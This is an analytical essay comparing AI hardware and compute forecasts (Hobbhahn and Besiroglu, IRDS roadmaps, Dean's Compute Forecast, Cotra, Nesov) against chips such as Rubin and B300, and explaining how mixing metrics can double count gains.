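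The calculation was run 1,000 times with different values. In each run, growth slows when transistors reach their smallest size and stops when cores can't get any simpler. The median dates were 2030 for the slowdown and 2033 for the stop. The resulting forecast was a plateau starting between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s.

Rubin is already inside that range, with 130 TFLOP/s in FP32. The table compares it with the H100, assuming that each of the 224 multiprocessors NVIDIA lists for Rubin has 128 cores, as on the H100:

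| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 cores | 16,896 | about 28,700 |
| FP32 speed from the equation | 47 TFLOP/s | 94 TFLOP/s |
| Actual FP32 speed | 67 TFLOP/s | 130 TFLOP/s |
| Actual FP32 speed per die | 67 TFLOP/s | 65 TFLOP/s |
| Transistors per core | 4.7 million | 11.7 million |

The equation has been fairly accurate. Both chips are about 1.4 times as fast as it predicts, including the one released five years after the data end. The trends for the features have been less accurate. The number of cores rose 1.7-fold in four years instead of the 2.8-fold the trend implies, and transistors per core more than doubled, although the forecast relies on that number eventually falling.

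FP32 speed per die has therefore been flat since 2022, even though transistor density roughly doubled over the same period. NVIDIA used the extra transistors mainly for tensor cores, which the forecast leaves out. The H100's tensor cores had already reached 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 in 2022, the top of the predicted range. Because the forecast covers only one kind of arithmetic, it is of little use for estimating the limits of AI chips.

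### Problems with process size and die area

Critics argued that the model should have used transistor density, which is available for most nodes. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu conceded that process size "seems to be a made-up term" but kept it because it correlated closely with the smallest real dimension of the transistor.

Their own figures show that this choice overstates how fast density grew. If process size were a length that halved every 4.76 years, its square would halve every 2.38 years, and density would double just as fast. (They give 3.23 years for the square, which does not follow from 4.76.) But transistor counts in their data doubled every 2.68 years, while the average die roughly doubled in area over a decade, so actual density must have doubled only about every 3.7 years.

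The floor of 0.7 nanometres has the same problem, because the number in a node's name can reach the atomic limit long before the transistors are that small. IBM's "0.7nm" design has 666 million transistors per square millimetre, so each transistor occupies an average of 1,500 square nanometres, the area of a square 39 nanometres on a side.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also argued that larger dies would hardly change the result. They cited Pollack's rule, by which a processor's speed rises with the square root of its area, so a die ten times as large would be about three times as fast. But the rule applies to enlarging a single core. For ten times as many cores, their own equation gives an 8.3-fold gain. They noted that their forecast also left out stacked chips and the possibility that rising research costs would slow the trend before any physical limit did.

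### Roadmaps and their dates

Dates for the end of transistor shrinking often come from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which IEEE publishes. Epoch AI quotes the 2022 edition's forecast that the shrinking of basic dimensions will "slow down and saturate around 2028". An earlier edition listed a half-pitch of 8 nanometres for 2028. The roadmap now lists that step for 2033 and adds a final step to 7 nanometres in 2034.

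The roadmap attributes the delay to improvements in cell design and packaging, such as backside power delivery, that have reduced the need for finer pitches. The delay therefore does not necessarily mean that engineers failed, and a forecast of pitch can be off by five years while density continues to rise.

Density has also fallen behind the roadmap. Epoch AI cites a 2021 forecast by a writer known as Veedrac, who argued that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. The 20-fold figure came from the IRDS roadmap, which implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, compared with 50 million on the GPUs of the time. TSMC expects its A14 process, due in 2028, to be 1.23 times as dense as N2. Applying that gain to the competing estimates for N2 gives 290 to 385 million transistors per square millimetre, about a third of the roadmap's figure. The 100-fold figure depends on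 stacking many layers of logic, which no manufacturer has yet tried at that scale.

Four years later, Veedrac reviewed the forecast and concluded that the evidence favoured those who thought Moore's law was in trouble, though it didn't settle the matter. The largest mistake Veedrac admitted was underestimating how much the stall in SRAM cell scaling would matter. DRAM density had grown slightly faster than expected, doubling about once a decade, and companies had spent far more on computing, as predicted.

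The review also overstates the density of Apple's M1 processor, giving it as 227 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the M1's 16 billion transistors would fit on a die of only 70 square millimetres. At 134 million, the density of Apple's A14 processor, which uses the same node, they would cover about 119 square millimetres, close to the M1's actual size. Starting from 227 million makes later chips look further behind the trend than they are.

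How accurate other forecasts from the period look depends on the number format. According to Epoch AI, Intel projected in 2022 that chips would reach 1,000 TFLOP/s around 2030. The H100 came within about 1 percent of that in 2022 when measured in FP16 on tensor cores, but Rubin is still almost eight times too slow in FP32 on ordinary cores. A participant in the discussion of Veedrac's forecast gave a 65 percent chance that operations per joule would rise tenfold by 2028. Between the A100 and Rubin, operations per joule rose 2.2- to 2.8-fold in FP16, but 19- to 25-fold if Rubin runs in FP4 and the A100 in FP16.

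### Performance per area times area produced

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied the hardware figures for the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast starts with the silicon that factories can turn into AI chips:

new compute per year = performance per unit of area × chip area produced

Dean expected the first factor to grow 1.35-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend, and the second 1.65-fold, for combined growth of about 2.25-fold a year. Packaging and HBM limited area. Dean expected the capacity for each to double every year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because the products were becoming harder to make. Wafers would become the limit only after 2027, when growth in chip production would fall to about 1.25-fold a year.

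| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Area produced, in H100-sized dies | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| New compute, in H100-equivalents | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Total compute, in H100-equivalents | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

The figure for 2027 includes a small boost from AI companies designing their own specialised chips with the help of AI.

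To check the 1.35, Dean compared the H100, widely used in 2024, with Rubin, which was expected to be widely used in 2027. The forecast gave Rubin 6,000 TFLOP/s in FP16, six times the H100's speed, but also 2.4 times the die area. Dividing 6 by 2.4 gives a 2.5-fold improvement in performance per area over three years, or a factor of about 1.35 a year. Without this division, the forecast would count the extra silicon twice, once in the speed of each chip and again in the area produced.

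### How the Rubin forecast compares with the chip

NVIDIA now sells Rubin with 4,000 TFLOP/s in FP16. Dean had multiplied the B200's speed by 2.4, explaining the gain as 1.2 for larger dies, 1.7 for the newer node and 1.1 for other improvements. Those three factors multiply to only 2.24. The table traces the whole difference, using the gains between the B200 and Rubin from the performance identity:

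| | Forecast | Actual | Forecast / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200's FP16 speed | 2,500 TFLOP/s | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 1.11 |
| Larger dies | 1.2× | 1.03× (est.) | 1.17 |
| Denser transistors | 1.7× | 1.57× (est.) | 1.08 |
| Other improvements | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.00 |
| Using 2.4 in place of 2.24 | | | 1.07 |
| Rubin's FP16 speed | 6,000 TFLOP/s | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 1.50 |

The largest error was in die area. Blackwell's two dies each nearly filled the reticle field, so a 20 percent increase would have required a third die. The split between area and density is uncertain because NVIDIA has not published Rubin's die area, but the number of transistors rose 1.62-fold, while the forecast implies a 2.04-fold rise.

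The forecast for performance per area was more accurate, since the error was mostly in area. Rubin has about twice the silicon area of the H100 and four times the FP16 speed, so performance per area doubled over the same three years instead of rising 2.5-fold as forecast. That is growth of 26 percent a year instead of 35 percent.

The result reverses at lower precision. Dean defined an H100-equivalent by TPP, and Rubin's TPP in FP4 is 8.9 times an H100's, well above the forecast of six. The forecast therefore measured total compute in a unit that counts gains from FP4 but checked its growth rate with FP16 speeds.

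### How the forecast of total compute compares

Dean's forecast for the world's total compute has been close. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Epoch AI counted more than 15 million. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slightly faster than the 2.2- to 2.4-fold growth in Dean's table. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did up to mid-2026, it will reach 39 million by the end of 2026, compared with the 40 million Dean forecast.

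But the forecast's total can be right even if its estimates of chip performance and silicon production are wrong. Epoch AI's count uses 8-bit speed, and by that measure the B300 has only about 16 percent more performance per square millimetre than the H100. Dean expected the average chip made in 2026 to be 64 percent better than the H100. If the average were only 16 percent better, producing 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 would take about 22 million H100-sized dies instead of 16 million. Factories would have made up for slower technical progress by producing more silicon. This is a rough inference, because Google's and other companies' chips also affect the average.

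The choice of base period matters at least as much. According to *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of an estimate by Epoch AI, total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI notes that this period includes the surge after ChatGPT, when quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold in a single year. From 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, capacity would reach 163 million two years later if it grew 3.3-fold a year, or 94 million if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

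The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, also graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It judged that compute had grown mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Across all its quantitative predictions, however, it put progress at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, so getting the amount of hardware right did not make the predictions about AI's abilities right. The 65 percent figure is an average by category, used because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent.

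Dean counted only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4. These thresholds exclude NVIDIA's H20 despite its high memory bandwidth. They are better suited to forecasting training than to forecasting how many users a system can serve.

### Budget times performance per dollar

Other forecasters start with money instead of silicon:

compute for training = budget × performance per dollar

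Ajeya Cotra used this approach in a 2020 report on "biological anchors". The report compares how much computation developers will be able to afford with estimates, some based on the human brain, of how much they would need to train a transformative AI. Cotra assumed that performance per dollar would double every 2.5 years. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected performance per dollar to level off after improving about a millionfold from 2020. That takes about 20 doublings, so growth at that rate would continue until about 2070.

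Performance per dollar has so far grown faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI measures growth of 49 percent a year since 2023, while Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years implies 32 percent, though shorter number formats account for part of the difference. Higher spending has contributed more to the growth in training compute, about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. The cost of the largest training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI finds.

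Cotra's ceiling is much higher than the plateau Hobbhahn and Besiroglu predicted, partly because it includes specialised hardware and greater economic efficiency. An apparent mistake in the later study also makes the two harder to compare. The study converts the plateau into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar over a three-year life. But a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second completes only about 10²² in three years, so the figure would be right only if the chip cost one dollar. At $10,000 per chip, the plateau is 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

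### Will growth slow after 2028?

If most growth comes from rising budgets, it must slow when budgets stop rising. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, worked out by how much, using the largest training systems and their full cost, including buildings and networking:

| Year | Training system | FP16 operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
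| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell GPUs | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | if the trend continues | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

System speed rises about 3.55-fold a year and system cost 2.35-fold. By 2030 a system on this trend would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thought impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If the budget stays fixed after 2028, speed grows only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. The 2,000-fold increase in speed from 2022 to 2028 would then take more than 22 years to repeat, until about 2050.

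Nesov's table gives 1.1 million H100s for 2026, and the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI. But the trend may already be slowing. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about a quarter of the 15 million that the trend gives for 2028. Developers could still match the trend by training one model across several sites.

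In the discussion below Nesov's article, a commenter whose growth rates match those in Dean's forecast proposed calculating the same total from the supply of silicon:

compute for training = performance per area × area produced worldwide × share used for one training run × time

For the years up to 2028, this gives 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or 3.3-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. The commenter held training time constant. After a slowdown, the commenter expected the area produced to grow 1.3-fold and performance per area 1.2-fold, for a total of 1.56-fold, noticeably faster than Nesov's 1.4.

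The commenter suspected that falling profit margins explained the gap, because they would make chips cheaper without technical progress. Nesov replied that margins made up at most 60 percent of a system's cost, so removing them entirely would save less than three of the 22 years, and could happen only once. Nesov then allowed for larger budgets, because the biggest technology companies of 2025 could invest three to four times as much a year, after inflation, as the largest projects of the dot-com boom had cost. If investment tripled by 2050 and two years of it went into one training system, the budget would be $840 billion and the date would move forward to about 2045. The commenter summarised this as investment growing 1.1-fold a year, which raised total growth to 1.1 × 1.4, or 1.54-fold, and brought the two methods close to agreement.

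The remaining question was whether chips could keep improving at that rate. The commenter split the historical 1.35-fold growth in performance per area into factors of 1.25 for transistor density and 1.1 for performance per transistor, and expected density to grow 1.1- to 1.2-fold a year through 2045. New kinds of chip might raise growth in performance per area to 1.25-fold. The commenter also expected a dollar to buy about 1.1 times as much chip area each year, because manufacturing costs would fall about 5 percent a year and a decline in NVIDIA's margin would give a one-time fourfold gain. Together, these estimates imply that performance per dollar would grow about 1.4-fold a year.

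Another participant objected that density had improved only because research spending had grown exponentially. If spending on AI chips stopped growing, the research budget would stop growing too, and density might stop improving, though phone makers could perhaps pay for the research instead. Nesov thought the current spending boom might still lead to improvements in the 2030s, because advances in chip manufacturing take many years. Nesov reasoned from the 1.4 figure as a long-standing trend, without claiming to know which technologies would sustain it.

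TSMC's plans are less favourable than either position, implying density growth of 6 to 7 percent a year from N2 to A14. That is below even the bottom of the commenter's range. Over the 17 years from 2028 to 2045, density would rise 22-fold at 20 percent a year, 5-fold at 10 percent and about 3-fold at 7 percent. FP16 performance per transistor has not risen since the H100. If it stayed flat, density grew 7 percent a year and a dollar still bought 1.1 times as much chip area each year, performance per dollar would grow only 18 percent a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase in performance on a fixed budget would take more than 45 years.

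Building chips from more dies does not solve this problem for a fixed budget, because the buyer pays for every die. Using fewer bits per number could help, but only until models become too inaccurate. The case for 40 percent a year therefore depends more on lower prices and new chip designs than on any density gains manufacturers have announced.

### Three forecasts from the same history

The choice of metric can change a forecast more than ten-fold even when the data are the same. Take NVIDIA's P100 from 2016 and B300 from 2025, count only FP16 speed without sparsity, and continue each trend for seven years:

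| Trend | P100 | B300 | Growth per year | Growth to 2032 | FP16 speed in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 25 MTr/mm² | 130 MTr/mm² (est.) | 20% | 3.6× | 8,100 TFLOP/s |
| Performance per dollar | 1 | 21.5 | 41% | 10.9× | 24,000 TFLOP/s |
| Performance per chip | 19 TFLOP/s | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 70% | 41× | 92,000 TFLOP/s |

The calculation is the same in each row:

speed in 2032 = 2,250 × (B300 value / P100 value)^(7/9)

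The performance-per-dollar index is the 118-fold gain in speed divided by the 5.5-fold rise in price that Epoch AI gives for the two chips.

The three results describe different things. A chip with the B300's area, clock rate and design but denser transistors would reach 8,100 TFLOP/s. The price of one B300 would buy 24,000 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA's fastest chip would reach 92,000 TFLOP/s if chip area, power and price keep growing and NVIDIA keeps finding improvements as large as the tensor core.

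The last condition is the most doubtful. Moving the start of the trend by one year, to the V100 in 2017, which already had tensor cores, lowers growth per chip to 44 percent a year and cuts the 2032 figure by more than two thirds, to about 28,000. Extrapolating the growth rate between the H100 and Rubin instead gives about 32,000.

The performance identity can also test whether a forecast is physically plausible. At the B300's speed per transistor, 92,000 TFLOP/s would require 8.5 trillion transistors. Even if density keeps growing 20 percent a year, three times as fast as TSMC plans, these transistors would cover 18,000 square millimetres, or about 21 reticle fields. TSMC's largest planned package for 2028 holds about ten large processor dies. At the B300's efficiency, the product would draw 45 kilowatts, or about 7 kilowatts if efficiency doubles every 2.6 years. Such a product would be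 closer to a wafer-scale system than to a present-day GPU.

### Matching the metric to the question

| Question | Suitable metric | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How much has manufacturing improved? | Logic density and SRAM density | Price, speed and power |
| How fast will the best chip be? | Peak speed per package in one number format | Price and memory bandwidth |
| How much compute can a given budget buy? | Performance per dollar for the whole system | Whether factories can supply enough chips |
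| How much compute can the industry make? | Performance per area × area produced | Whether buyers can pay for it |
| How many AI agents can run at once? | Memory bandwidth, or an index that includes memory and links | Speed in training |

For this reason, Dean used TPP to measure total compute but memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. The choice matters because the world's capacity to run agents has recently grown much faster than its peak computing speed.

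Forecasts that combine metrics can count the same gain twice. With Dean's factors, a chip that becomes six times faster over three years improves 1.82-fold a year before correcting for die area. Multiplying this uncorrected rate by 1.65 for area produced would give threefold growth a year instead of 2.2-fold, and 27 times the compute after three years instead of 11.

Forecasters can also count a gain twice by mixing the money and silicon calculations. Budget times performance per dollar already includes the gain from denser transistors, because they are one reason a dollar buys more performance. Multiplying by density growth as well counts that gain again. Adding the effect of falling margins also double counts if the historical trend in performance per dollar already includes price cuts. It is safer to use the two calculations to check each other, as in the exchange with Nesov.

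A forecast that counts hardware and software improvements separately can count the gain from a new number format twice. Suppose developers switch from 8-bit numbers to FP4 and a chip runs their model twice as fast. The hardware trend may already include that gain if it uses TPP or peak FP4 speed, and the software trend may include it again if it measures how much less computing time a model needs. If both include it, the forecast shows a fourfold improvement when users get a twofold one.
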